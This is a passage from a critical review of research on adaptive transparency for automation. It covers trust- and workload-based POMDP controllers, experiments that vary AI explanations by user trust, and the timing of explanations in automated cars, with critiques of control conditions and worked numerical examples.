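On both measures, the adaptive policies fell between fixed low and fixed high transparency. The parameter ζ sets how much correct decisions count relative to speed, and higher values brought the results closer to those of fixed high transparency. With ζ = 0.91, people made better decisions than with fixed medium transparency but took longer. Akash and colleagues correctly conclude that an engineer can use ζ to choose a balance between accuracy and speed, but an engineer can also choose that balance without estimating anyone's trust or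 workload.

*Collaborative Decision Making with Responsible AI* (2024) extends the armour model to a display with up to three indicators of how certain the system is. It estimates users' trust and workload at each level but leaves the adaptive controller to later work, so it also does not show whether adaptive transparency does better than a fixed display.

### What switching at random would achieve

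Suppose a system tosses a coin before each building and shows high transparency on heads and low on tails. If each display affects only the decision it accompanies, both average scores will fall halfway between those of the two fixed levels. More generally, showing high transparency on a random share *p* of buildings gives:

average score = *p* × score with fixed high + (1 − *p*) × score with fixed low

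Plotted on a graph of one score against the other, these mixtures form a straight line between the two fixed levels. An adaptive policy has to lie on the better side of that line to show that its timing is useful. In this invented example, both adaptive policies fall between the fixed levels on both measures, but only one beats the coin:

| Policy | Lost through armour choices | Spent deciding | Total |
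|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | 140 s | 15 s | 155 s |
| Always high | 100 s | 45 s | 145 s |
| High or low at random, half the time each | 120 s | 30 s | 150 s |
| Adaptive policy A | 125 s | 35 s | 160 s |
| Adaptive policy B | 110 s | 30 s | 140 s |

Policy A is worse than the coin on both measures, and also takes longer in total than either fixed level.

Akash and colleagues chart the average scores without stating their values, and they do not compare the adaptive policies with a random mixture of fixed transparency levels. Their written results do not show that any adaptive policy did better than such a mixture. The policy with ζ = 0.91 led to better decisions but slower responses than fixed medium transparency, and a random mixture of medium and high transparency would also do this.

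A simpler test would judge each policy by the goal it was designed to achieve. At ζ = 0.50, that goal was to minimise total time. A random mixture's total is an average of the fixed levels' totals, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. If the adaptive policy's total were lower than that of every fixed level, it would also be lower than that of every random mixture. The researchers do not report these totals, but they could calculate them from the data they have, along with the equivalent weighted totals for the other two policies. The comparison with low transparency would have to use data from different people, because nobody in the validation experiments had a mission with fixed low transparency.

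A condition that switches the display at random would still be a better comparison than a calculated line. Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that random switching may stop people from learning to use a fuller display. If switching itself does harm, an adaptive policy could show information at the right times and still only match the line.

### Giving someone else's displays to a user

A yoked control accounts for the effects of switching displays. The experimenter records the sequence of displays that an adaptive system gives one user, then gives the same sequence to a second user regardless of that user's state. Both users see the same amount of information, and their displays change at the same points. If people with the adaptive system do better on average than their yoked partners, it is probably because their displays matched their state.

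In the armour task, the two users would also need the same buildings and the same recommendations in the same order. The controller chose its display partly according to whether the robot recommended light or heavy armour, and the control should preserve that relationship. If the yoked users then did just as well, designers could choose displays according to the robot's recommendation alone, without estimating trust or workload.

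A yoked user may get the most detailed display when they are busiest, so the adaptive system might do better only because bad timing hurt the yoked group. The experiment should therefore include a group with the best fixed level.

A memory experiment in *Balancing the Mental Load*, by van Sinttruije, Oliehoek and Oertel, shows why this kind of control is useful. In a simulated bomb-disposal task, an agent told participants which wires to remember, between three and ten at a time. For two groups of 40, the agent used a POMDP to estimate each person's memory capacity from whether they recalled the wires correctly. One group had a POMDP based on published theory, and the other had a version fine-tuned on data from other participants. For a third group of 40, the agent followed a simple rule, adding a wire after each correct answer and removing one after two failures in a row.

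People recalled the wires correctly more often with either POMDP than with the simple rule, although the average number of wires did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers therefore come close to controlling for the amount of information. But their baseline was also adaptive, and it was designed to increase the load until people failed. According to their fitted regression, the chance of a correct answer with the simple rule fell from about 75% on the first of the 12 trials to 34% on the last. With the theory-based POMDP, it rose from about 41% to 83%. (These percentages are calculated from the published coefficients.)

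The POMDP also had a built-in timetable, in which capacity tended to grow over the first five trials, drop when the task became more stressful, and decline again in the last four as people tired. A preset schedule with no estimate of the individual might have produced some of the same benefit, and yoking would show how much. The experiment also varied the number of items to remember rather than the amount of explanation, and did not address trust, so it is only indirect evidence about adaptive transparency.

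### Matching explanations to trust

For more direct evidence, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, varied the explanations shown with an AI's advice according to how much people said they trusted it. Laypeople with at least an undergraduate degree answered science questions with two options, and doctors chose between four diagnoses for a list of symptoms. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors, and each person worked through 30 problems.

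For each problem, the participant:

1. chose an answer alone;
2. saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and could change their own;
3. learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, which let the researchers control how often it was right. A well-calibrated version, whose stated confidence matched its accuracy, was right 71% of the time. An overconfident version, used only for the science questions, was right 64% of the time. Without help, laypeople were right 67% of the time and doctors 74%.

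The researchers first checked that trust was related to mistakes, using problems where the participant and the AI initially disagreed. When doctors reported high trust, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% when it was higher.

In the adaptive conditions, participants whose last rating was below 5 saw a supporting explanation, three or four sentences arguing for the AI's answer. Those whose rating was above 8 saw a counter-explanation, which gave one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. The language model GPT-4o wrote both kinds of explanation in advance. Srinivasan and Thomason tested each kind separately before combining them.

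Compared with no explanations, the adaptive versions had these effects across the two science settings and the diagnosis task:

| Measure | Supporting explanation at low trust | Counter-explanation at high trust |
|---|---|---|
| The mistake it targeted | 13–31% less under-reliance | 10–23% less over-reliance |
| Total inappropriate reliance | 9–38% lower | 19–36% lower |
| Accuracy of final decisions | 10–19% higher | 8–20% higher |

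All of the improvements from counter-explanations were statistically significant, as were most of those from supporting explanations. Supporting explanations helped most when the AI was overconfident, which was also when people most often reported low trust.

The headline result is up to 38% less inappropriate reliance, which is the sum of the under-reliance and over-reliance rates. This sum can reach 200%, so the result does not mean 38% fewer wrong decisions. The wording also leaves it unclear whether 38% is a proportional reduction or a number of percentage points. The result covers only problems where the participant had reported low trust and initially disagreed with the AI. Improvements were generally smaller across all disagreements.

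Srinivasan and Thomason also tested both kinds of explanation in the same session, with the well-calibrated AI. People who received both kinds made more accurate decisions, on the science questions and on the diagnoses, than people who received only one kind or neither.

### Why explaining every answer was worse

An adaptive system is more complicated than one that explains everything, so it should have to beat that too. Srinivasan and Thomason included groups who saw an explanation with every answer:

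| Setting | Supporting explanation every time | Counter-explanation every time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, well-calibrated AI | More under-reliance when trust was low | Less benefit than the adaptive version |
| Science questions, overconfident AI | Better reliance when trust was low, but not overall | Worse than no explanation when trust was high |
| Diagnoses, well-calibrated AI | Better reliance when trust was low, but less accurate decisions overall | Less benefit than the adaptive version |

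When participants report low trust, the adaptive group sees the same kind of supporting explanation as the group that always gets one. The difference between the groups at those moments must therefore come from what participants saw earlier. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always saw explanations met so many misleading ones that they stopped believing them. This is plausible because the researchers had instructed GPT-4o to argue convincingly for every option, including the wrong ones.

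If they are right, explanations may have worked better in the adaptive group partly because they appeared less often. A system that showed explanations equally rarely, but at random, might have done just as well. Srinivasan and Thomason had no random or yoked group, so their comparison with constant explanations supports showing explanations less often but cannot establish that trust is the right signal for when to show them.

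### Slowing people down

Some of the benefit may also have come from waiting. Participants shown a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds after the advice appeared before making a final decision. Srinivasan and Thomason studied the effect of slowing down by itself in another experiment with the science questions and the well-calibrated AI, using ten-second delays without explanations.

When trust was high, participants saw the AI's answer and had to wait before deciding. This reduced their over-reliance and made their decisions more accurate. When trust was low, they had to wait for the answer itself and saw a message that the AI was thinking, though it was doing no extra work. The wait and the message had little effect.

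The forced pause at high trust suggests that people sometimes accept bad advice because they decide too quickly, and that time to reconsider can help without extra information. However, the experiment does not show whether supporting explanations worked at low trust because of their content, since the low-trust delay came before the advice and participants could not use it to think the advice over. A better control would show the advice without an explanation and impose the same 15-second wait.

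### How much to believe the gains

Comparing people at moments of low trust has a subtler flaw, because a supporting explanation can change how much someone trusts the AI, and therefore whether their next answer counts as a low-trust one. People in the adaptive group leave the comparison when their trust recovers, while similar people in the group without explanations may remain in it. After the first few problems, the researchers may be comparing different kinds of people, even though they assigned the groups at random.

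Srinivasan and Thomason could avoid this problem by comparing only each participant's first moment of low trust, because the two groups have had the same experience until then. But that would leave at most one decision per person, and the samples were already small. The pattern was similar when they calculated results for each person before averaging. But most conditions had fewer than ten people with enough low-trust decisions to measure under-reliance, or enough high-trust decisions to measure over-reliance, and fewer than five with enough to measure both.

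Another limit is that the AI was not much more accurate than the participants. If a layperson is right 67% of the time, the well-calibrated AI is right 71% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, then the AI is right in about 55% of their disagreements on a two-option question, so a participant who doubts the AI more loses little accuracy. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the same calculation gives about 90%, so doubting it would reduce accuracy much more.

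Suppose a counter-explanation reduces acceptance of wrong advice by 14 percentage points. With the 71% AI, it would still improve accuracy on those disagreements if acceptance of right advice fell by less than about 12 points. With the 95% AI, a fall of about 1.5 points would cancel the benefit. Both figures again assume that mistakes are unrelated. Srinivasan and Thomason recognise that high trust may be less of a problem when the AI is much more accurate than its user, and suggest adapting to whether trust is warranted rather than to how high it is.

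They also replaced the simulated AI with LLaMA-3.1-8B, a small language model, and gave 60 laypeople the science questions. The model generated ten answers to each question, each with its reasoning. Its recommendation was the most common answer, and its confidence was the share of the ten that gave that answer. When their trust was low, participants in the adaptive group saw one of the model's arguments for the recommendation. When it was high, they saw an argument for the other answer if the model had produced one.

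| Trust before the decision | Measure | No explanations | Adaptive explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low or high | Final accuracy | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Low or high | Total inappropriate reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| Low | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Total inappropriate reliance fell by 15.3 percentage points, or about 18% of the original figure. Srinivasan and Thomason report no significance tests for this experiment and had no group that always saw explanations. But the result is encouraging, because real models make mistakes in less convenient ways than simulated ones. The counter-explanations may also have been more informative here. Participants saw them only when at least one of the model's ten answers differed from its recommendation, so seeing them was a sign of the model's uncertainty.

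Participants in all of these experiments reported their trust after every problem, which few users would do in practice. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from behaviour instead, but had little success.

### A warning that did not help

*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested a way of responding to misplaced trust. Participants agreed or disagreed with automated advice in the vehicle task from the University of Western Australia, using both low and high transparency. In one group, participants whose trust was inappropriate received a message telling them to take their time and check the display carefully.

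These messages did not make participants more accurate at accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, nor did they increase the benefit of high transparency. High transparency improved accuracy, and participants also decided faster, reported less workload, and rated trust and usability higher. In this experiment, a more transparent fixed display helped more than messages that responded to the user's state.

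This seems to conflict with Srinivasan and Thomason's results, especially as the messages responded to inappropriate trust rather than merely low or high trust. The most likely reason for the difference is how the systems responded. Telling people to slow down is weaker than making them wait, and telling them to check the display gives them no new reason to doubt the advice. The finding also fits Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that people check when checking is worth the effort, since a reminder doesn't make checking easier or more rewarding.

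However, the tasks also differ. Srinivasan and Thomason had participants commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, which may have made them more willing to question it. To find the cause, researchers would have to test a message, a forced pause and a counter-explanation on the same task with the same trigger.

### Should high trust bring more explanation or less?

Designers disagree about which users should see more. Two of the three armour policies showed the most to people whose trust appeared very high. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for emergency teams that would also give more detail to people who trust it, but for a different reason. The system would estimate trust from workload, stress, emotion and the AI's performance, using signals such as brain activity, heart rate and gaze.

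| Scheme | When trust is low | When trust is high | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armour controller, ζ = 0.91 and 0.95 | Low or medium transparency | High transparency when trust is very high | Let trusting users check the advice |
| Srinivasan and Thomason | Supporting explanation | Counter-explanation or forced pause | Correct a bias in either direction |
| Fernando and colleagues | Short explanation if workload is also high | Detailed explanation if workload is low | Avoid overload and build trust |

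Fernando and colleagues leave implementing and testing their proposal to future work. Some of its rules also equate workload or mood with trust. A user with high workload or negative emotion is estimated to have low trust, whatever they believe about the AI. A calm user with little to do is estimated to have high trust, even if they have good reason to think the AI is failing. It may be sensible to show the busy user less than the calm user, but the reason would be that the busy user has less time to read.

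The proposal's aim is also risky. Although Fernando and colleagues discuss calibration, they say the ultimate goal of the explanations is to increase trust and reduce workload over time. For times when the AI performs badly, they suggest corrective or reassuring explanations to recover trust, along with indicators of confidence. If a rescue drone is making mistakes, reassurance could encourage its operator to follow it when they shouldn't.

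Fernando and colleagues suggest that simulated people could help validate such systems on a large scale. In *When to Trust the Machine*, Hani, Margondai and colleagues simulated 24 million decisions about an automated driving assistant. They compared four fixed levels of transparency and found that the highest reduced errors in trust calibration by 42.5%. However, the simulated drivers could respond to transparency only in ways the model allowed, so a simulation like this can't show how people will react to a rule, though it can help researchers choose which rule to test.

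Differences in what the displays contain explain much of the disagreement about whether to show more or less as trust rises. The thermal images in the armour task could support the robot's advice or contradict it, so it made sense to show them to someone who might accept the advice too readily. A one-sided argument for the AI's answer may persuade a sceptic to reconsider, but a user who already trusts the AI too much needs evidence against the answer. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore gave extra text when trust was very low or very high and the least text in between, so the amount neither rises nor falls consistently with trust.

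Reversing their rule would test this directly. One group would see supporting explanations when trust is low and counter-explanations when it is high, as before, and another group would see the reverse. If the reversed rule worked as well, the benefit would have come from occasional interruptions, and measuring trust would have helped only with timing them.

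## What changes when the automation acts and the person monitors?

When a system gives advice, its user is prompted to make a decision. A driver monitoring an automated car gets no such prompt. They have to notice that something is wrong, judge whether the car will deal with it, and brake in time, all within a few seconds. Looking at a display uses up some of that time. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 14 metres during a one-second glance away from the road.

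Monitoring can also be harder than it feels. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, cite a 2019 study by Stapel and colleagues in which automated driving reduced drivers' perceived workload, but monitoring the automation caused higher cognitive load than driving manually. Jeevanandam and Jain add that some drivers trust the automation too much to stay alert, and that a request to take over may not make those drivers safer.

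The behaviour of someone monitoring automation also reveals less than the behaviour of someone receiving advice. In the armour task, participants had to agree or disagree with every recommendation. A driver who leaves the car in charge may trust it, be daydreaming, or not have seen the hazard. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) separates trust from readiness, because a person can be willing to hand over control but unable to take it back. It also warns that a trust model fitted to a route-planning study may not work for both advice and driving.

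### Letting trust and workload affect each other

Akash and colleagues designed their driving model for the Level 2 car with the red and blue boxes. Like the armour model, it is a POMDP with two hidden states, trust and workload, each either low or high. The rest is different:

| Part of the model | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Display | Boxes on or off |
| Car's reliability | Low, medium or high |
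| Scene | Light or heavy traffic, with or without pedestrians |
| Control | The driver has taken over, or has left the car in charge |
| Gaze | On the road, a vehicle, a pedestrian, the sidewalk or something else |

The controller sets only the boxes. Reliability again depends on how early the car stops at an intersection, and a stop 5 to 15 metres before the line counts as medium reliability. The researchers compare this to how aggressively the car drives, so "low reliability" here means a late stop rather than a failure to detect something.

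The main change from the armour model is that trust and workload can influence each other. Let T and W be the driver's current trust and workload, T′ and W′ their values at the next moment, and *a* the combination of display, reliability and scene. With the armour model's assumptions, the probability of the next pair of states would be:

P(T′, W′ | T, W, *a*) = P(T′ | T, *a*) × P(W′ | W, *a*)

In the driving model it is:

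P(T′, W′ | T, W, *a*) = P(T′ | T, W, *a*) × P(W′ | T, W, *a*)

The driver's next levels of trust and workload now each depend on the current levels of both. For example, an overloaded driver might lose trust faster, and a distrustful driver might become busier because they check the automation more.

This coupling lets workload affect the choice of display even when the designer cares only about trust. Suppose a driver distrusts a reliable car, and these are the (invented) chances that their trust recovers over the next few seconds:

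| Display | Workload is low | Workload is high |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on | 30% | 10% |
| Boxes off | 15% | 15% |

To help trust recover, the controller should turn the boxes on if it estimates that the chance of high workload is below 75%. Without coupling between trust and workload, each display's chance of restoring trust would be the same at every workload level, and workload would matter only if the designer penalised it separately.

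Coupling adds parameters, so the model needs more data. To keep it small, Akash and colleagues fitted versions with different variables and compared how well they predicted data not used in the fitting, with a penalty for extra parameters. The version they chose leaves out traffic density and includes a direct effect of pedestrians on workload but not on trust. That still works out to 72 transition probabilities, twice as many as without coupling. They had 240 intersection crossings by ten people to fit this driving model. The armour model had only 48 transition probabilities, and they fitted it to data from almost 20 times as many people.

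The data also have to cover every pairing of trust and workload in each condition. To learn how a relaxed but distrustful driver responds to the boxes in a reliable car, researchers need drivers who took over from a reliable car while relaxed, and there may have been very few. Recording gaze 25 times a second produces many observations, but consecutive ones are often repeats, because a driver who is looking at a pedestrian in one frame is usually still looking at them in the next.

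### What the simulator data showed

Each participant completed eight drives of four to five minutes, one for every combination of boxes, traffic and pedestrians. The researchers analysed three intersections per drive. The "automation" replayed a drive that a researcher had recorded. If a participant took over, the replay resumed when they released the brake.

In the fitted model, every driver starts with high trust and a 42% chance of high workload. Drivers in the low-trust state always take over, and drivers in the high-trust state nearly always leave the car in charge. The trust estimate is therefore almost a record of who is driving, and a nervous driver with a foot over the brake is classed as high-trust until they press it.

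Akash and colleagues chart how trust and workload would develop if conditions stayed the same, rather than listing the transition probabilities:

- **Boxes:** In most conditions, trust fell faster without the boxes, to an equal or lower level. Workload settled at an equal or higher level with them.
- **Reliability:** Trust stayed very high in a highly reliable car, with or without boxes. In a car of medium reliability, it declined over time.
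- **Pedestrians:** Workload was more likely to be high when pedestrians were present.

The boxes also kept trust high when the car's reliability was low. The researchers say this is because drivers could make better-informed decisions, but it could equally be over-trust. The boxes marked other cars and pedestrians, which doesn't tell drivers whether their own car will stop in time. By the study's standard, high trust in an unreliable car is a mistake.

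### When the boxes come on

Akash and colleagues calculated the switching rule by giving the controller 1 point when trust and reliability were both high or both low, and subtracting 1 point when one was high and the other low. The score was always zero at medium reliability. Points one second in the future counted a little over a third as much as immediate ones, and points three seconds ahead counted only about 5% as much, which is a short horizon for a driver who has to notice a problem and brake.

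For intersections without pedestrians, the resulting rule is:

| Car's reliability | Boxes |
|---|---|
| Low | On |
| Medium | On when trust and workload both appear low |
| High | On only when workload appears low |

When pedestrians are present, the controller also turns the boxes on at low reliability, but the paper contradicts itself about the other two reliability levels. It says that the controller avoids the boxes when workload is high, but also that the controller uses them even at high workload if there are pedestrians. The researchers suggest that pedestrians make the situation seem riskier, which could lower trust if the boxes are off. In their model, however, pedestrians can affect trust only through workload.

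The rule for low reliability seems to conflict with the scoring. The controller loses a point for high trust in an unreliable car, and the charts show that the boxes keep trust high in that case, so the controller should apparently turn them off. Akash and colleagues explain that the boxes help the driver make an informed decision, but the model has no variable for how well informed the driver is. The individual transition probabilities might resolve the conflict, since the charts show only how trust develops from one starting point.

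The rule for medium reliability has a more practical problem, because the model rarely treats trust as low unless the driver has already taken over. Taken literally, the rule leaves the boxes off while the car is driving and turns them on after the driver brakes, too late to help the driver decide whether to brake.

The researchers computed this rule from the recorded data and left testing it on drivers to future work. Jeevanandam and Jain cite the study to support the claim that selectively increasing transparency can relieve the mental burden of opaque automation. But the study did not test this claim, and its fitted model predicts that the boxes leave workload the same or raise it.

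### What a wandering gaze means

The model's estimate of workload depends on how widely the driver looks around. Akash and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is higher when looks are spread more evenly across the five categories:

S = −Σ *p* log *p*

Here *p* is the share of looks in each category. A driver who directs 80% of their looks at the road and 20% at vehicles has an entropy of 0.72 bits, while one who divides their looks equally among all five categories has 2.32 bits. In the high-workload state, the one with higher entropy, drivers looked more at pedestrians, the sidewalk and other things, including buildings, the sky and the car's interior.

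Drivers can look at pedestrians only when some are present, so the finding that pedestrians raise workload may partly reflect drivers having something to look at. The boxes could have a similar effect if they draw drivers' eyes to pedestrians. A bored driver looking at buildings might also appear overloaded.

The assumption that gaze depends on workload and not on trust is weaker still. Hergeth and colleagues (2016) and Lu and Sarter (2019) found a link between gaze and trust. Akash and colleagues respond that intuitive processes that questionnaires don't capture might explain this link. That is a reason to be careful about what questionnaires measure, but it doesn't show that gaze is unrelated to trust.

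They also expect the coupling between trust and workload to account for any overlap, but it can do so only partly, because it describes how one state later changes the other. It doesn't help determine whether a driver is looking around now because they are busy or because they distrust the automation.

Other researchers have used eye tracking to estimate trust or workload. In a table of earlier work, Jeevanandam and Jain list a 2021 study by Azevedo-Sa and colleagues that combined it with other signals to estimate trust in automated driving. They also list a 2023 study by Luo and colleagues that used gaze and pupil size to estimate the workload of people driving a vehicle remotely. In their Army experiment, Vogl and colleagues counted long looks at automated tasks as distrust.

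This ambiguity affects the switching rule. A driver who distrusts a reliable car may keep checking the surroundings, and the model would classify the scattered gaze as high workload. At an intersection without pedestrians, the controller would then turn the boxes off, even though they might have reassured the driver.

To test the assumption, researchers could ask drivers to rate their trust and workload, then check whether gaze still predicts trust among drivers with similar workload in the same scene. Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) collected suitable data for *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*. Their 16 participants wore eye-tracking glasses and rated their trust, workload and perceived risk at intersections, but the paper does not analyse the eye-tracking data.

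### Later driving studies

The 2025 experiment used a simulated Level 3 car, which also drives itself but needs a driver who can take over. Construction zones made parts of the route more complex. In the model that Jeevanandam and Jain fitted to each driver, trust, perceived risk and workload all change according to the same kind of equation:

next value = *a* × current value + *b* × task complexity + *c*

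In the model, each driver has personal thresholds for trust, perceived risk and workload, and uses the automation when trust or workload is above its threshold or perceived risk is below its threshold. The same level of trust can therefore lead one driver to rely on the car and another to take over. When fitted to the whole drive, the model was right about who was in control more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. For seven drivers whom it described well, the model was then fitted to the first half of each drive and used to predict the second half. Its accuracy was above 80% for four of the seven.

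Workload affected reliance for only one driver, perhaps because nobody had a second task. The model also leaves out coupling between trust and workload because Akash had found it weak in his dissertation. The 2020 switching rule does not include workload in its scoring, so workload affects the boxes only through that coupling. This is a problem if the coupling is weak. A designer who wants to protect busy drivers would do better to give high workload its own penalty in the scoring.

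The 2026 study by Jeevanandam and Jain used a similar simulator task with 20 drivers. Its software keeps a range of possible values instead of assigning a probability to each state. Every second, it calculates which values the driver could have reached and removes any that are inconsistent with whether the driver is using the automation. For 11 drivers, the range agreed with at least 75% of their later self-ratings. A wide range is more likely to agree, and the average range covered anywhere from 0.4% to 38% of the possible values.

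The software also predicted whether drivers would be using the automation a minute later. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it averaged 0.82, compared with 0.76 for a more conventional method. However, the automation was always reliable, so the experiment could not show whether the software detects drivers who trust faulty automation. Two of the 20 participants crashed into a vehicle or an object, presumably after taking over, since the automation could have driven the whole route without error.

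Neither experiment changed the display in response to the driver's state. The 2026 paper leaves that test to future work, though it cites several other systems that adapted to their users and improved performance or safety. A fitted model may also need updating between drives. In *Inferring Takeover and Trust in SAE Level 2 Automated Vehicles*, Konishi studied drivers in two simulator sessions a week apart and found that trust developed differently in each, although a single model might capture both patterns.

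*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) used an algorithm to optimise the design of in-car displays, and reports higher trust, better comprehension and lower cognitive load. These results are encouraging for display design, but deciding when to switch a display on is a separate problem. To test switching, researchers would have to compare a state-dependent display with the best fixed one, and count late and unnecessary take-overs as well as measuring trust.

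## Should an explanation come before or after the action?

There are four moments when a car can tell its driver why it brakes, and the driver can use the explanation differently at each.

| Moment | Example | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Before use | A tutorial on what confuses the sensors | Prepare, by learning what to expect and when to use the system |
| Just before the action | A spoken warning seconds before the car brakes | Veto the action, or brace for it |
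| During the action | A symbol marking the obstacle while the car slows | Monitor whether the car is responding to the right thing |
| After the action | A spoken reason once the car has stopped | Learn for next time |

The armour controller adjusted how much information it showed with each recommendation, but always showed it at the same point. An adaptive system can also adjust the timing.

### Before the drive

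In their second experiment, Kraus et al. varied what 47 people knew about an automated car before they rode in it. Some learned that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors, and that the car would then stop at the roadside. They also practised such a stop. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

About half of each group then experienced a malfunction during the drive. Average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 out of 7 among people who had not received the fuller briefing, then recovered to 5.55 by the next measurement. Trust hardly changed among those who had received it (5.75, 5.67 and 5.83). The fuller briefing warned people about a weakness, but it did not significantly lower their trust before the drive.

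Only 23 people experienced the malfunction, and Kraus et al. tested each group for a dip in trust without testing whether the dips differed between groups. The briefing also combined an explanation with practice. In their first experiment, all 31 participants practised a malfunction without learning its cause, and the 16 who had another one during the drive still temporarily lost trust. That suggests the explanation helped more than the practice, though the experiments differed in other ways.

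It is less clear that steady trust was better calibrated. People who got the briefing did not trust the car significantly less when they heard about its weakness or saw it. Their steady trust may be reasonable, since the car stopped safely as promised, but it doesn't show that they would have supervised the car better.

### Seven seconds before, or one second after

Researchers at the University of Michigan compared explanations given just before a car acted with explanations given just after. *Explanations and Expectations* (Haspiel, Du and colleagues, 2018) reported preliminary results from eight people, none of them significant. *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) used the same design with 32 people. The larger study is probably the completed version of the smaller one, so the two are not independent evidence.

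Each participant sat in a driving simulator for four drives of six to eight minutes, one per condition:

- no explanation;
- a spoken explanation seven seconds before the car acted;
- a spoken explanation within one second after it acted;
- an explanation beforehand, then a request for permission seven seconds later, which the driver could refuse.

Three times per drive, the car did something unexpected but sensible, such as changing route. It did all the driving and never prompted anyone to take over.

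| Outcome | Results for 32 people |
|---|---|
| Trust rating | Higher with the explanation beforehand than with none (p = .013), one afterwards (p = .018) or a permission request (p = .04) |
| Trust ranking | The explanation beforehand and the permission request both ranked above the other two (p < .001) |
| Preference | Higher with the explanation beforehand than with none (p = .013) or a permission request (p = .031) |
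| Anxiety | No significant difference (p = .666) |
| Workload | No significant difference (p = .09) |

When Du and colleagues averaged the results for explanations given before and after the action, explanations did not significantly raise trust or preference compared with no explanation. They conclude that an explanation has to come before the action to be worth giving. They also say that people preferred explanations before the action to explanations after it, but they don't list this among the significant differences in preference.

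The workload result is weak evidence about busy drivers. Ratings averaged 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 20, so there was hardly any workload to reduce.

A more serious problem is that each condition used different events. The explanations given before the car acted were about an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car, while those given afterwards were about a police car on the shoulder, a truck that had stopped abruptly and a road hazard. Drivers may have trusted the car less after a sudden lane change than after a gradual slowdown, whenever the explanation came. Rotating the events through the conditions would have settled this. It is plausible that earlier explanations raise trust, and Du and colleagues cite other studies in which explanations beforehand raised trust or acceptance, but the difference in events weakens their own evidence.

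The car also never made a mistake, so the experiment cannot show whether an early explanation helps a driver catch one. Drivers had the most power to catch a mistake when the car asked permission, but participants thought a car that asked was less intelligent than one that explained and went ahead (p = .041).

Trust may be the wrong measure for explanations that come after the action. In *Why do I have to drive now?* (2018), by Körber and colleagues, 20 of 40 people received an explanation for each request to take over driving. According to Du and colleagues, the explanations did not significantly raise trust, but people felt they better understood the system and the reasons for the requests. If the explanations are meant to help drivers learn for next time, researchers should test whether drivers can predict the next request.

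An explanation after the action may be needed by people who were not in the car. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) describes a scenario in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly and nobody sees it. Investigators can use an explanation only after the crash, when a record of what the car detected and which rules it applied would help them find the cause.

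### What the car is doing, or why

The best time for a message depends partly on its content. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) had 64 students drive a simulated car that braked automatically when something suddenly blocked the road. About a second before the car braked, a quarter of the students heard what it was doing ("Car is braking"), a quarter heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), a quarter heard both, and the rest heard nothing.

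Students who heard only what the car was doing drove worst, running off the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who heard both messages. Students who heard why the car was acting, with or without the other message, rated it as more intelligent, helpful and reliable overall. Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" encouraged drivers to leave responsibility to the car, while hearing the reason helped them anticipate what was coming.

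They also report that the combined message made drivers feel worst, and blame information overload. This result is hard to trust. They describe the score as an average of ratings out of 10, with higher numbers meaning better feelings, yet the combined message scored 15.57 and the reason alone scored 11.75. The numbers look like sums of negative ratings that nobody reversed, which would fit the conclusion but not the stated method. The reported p-value (p < .001) is also wrong, because the test statistic corresponds to about .02. The evidence for the driving result is also weak, because it was the only significant result among six measures of driving.

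Still, timing could explain why "Car is braking" helped so little. The driver can feel the car braking one second later, so the message is redundant almost immediately. The reason for braking stays useful for longer, since the driver may not have seen the obstacle. A message about the action would be more useful seven seconds ahead, when it would be a prediction. Testing this would require varying content and timing in the same experiment. Koo and colleagues kept the timing constant, and Du and colleagues always gave both the action and the reason.

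### A braking event, second by second

Suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h brakes hard, at 6 metres per second squared, and stops just short of an obstacle. Braking takes 2.3 seconds and 16 metres. A full spoken explanation lasts three seconds, and the driver needs another 1.5 seconds to respond. (The braking rate and both of these times are assumptions.)

| Message starts | Message ends | Driver can respond | Distance to obstacle at the start | Use |
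|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s before braking | 4 s before | 2.5 s before | 113 m | Veto or prepare |
| 4.5 s before | 1.5 s before | As braking starts | 79 m | Last chance to veto |
| 1 s before | 2 s after | 3.5 s after | 30 m | None until the car has stopped |
| 1 s after | 4 s after | 5.5 s after | 5 m | Learn for next time |

A message that starts one second before braking comes too late to serve as an advance explanation, because the car has been stationary for more than a second by the time the driver has heard the message and responded.

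A warning should name the hazard first, because drivers can respond before the message ends. If "Obstacle ahead" takes one second to say, a driver who hears it one second before braking can respond while the car is still moving at about 18 km/h, which is better but leaves the driver little to decide.

Seven seconds' notice also requires the car to recognise the problem from 113 metres away. It might recognise a stationary truck that early, but not a pedestrian who steps off the kerb. Earlier predictions will be wrong more often, so a car that always explained in advance would announce some manoeuvres it never made. For sudden hazards, the car should brake immediately and explain afterwards.

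An explanation can also delay a request to take over. For example, a car may be two seconds into a three-second explanation when its software finds that the driver must take over within 4.5 seconds. The request takes one second to speak, and the driver needs three more to regain control. If the request interrupts the explanation, the driver is in control with half a second to spare, but if it waits for the explanation to finish, the driver is half a second late.

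The rest of the explanation can come after the action, once the driver has dealt with the situation and can listen to it.

### Holding an explanation for a quieter moment

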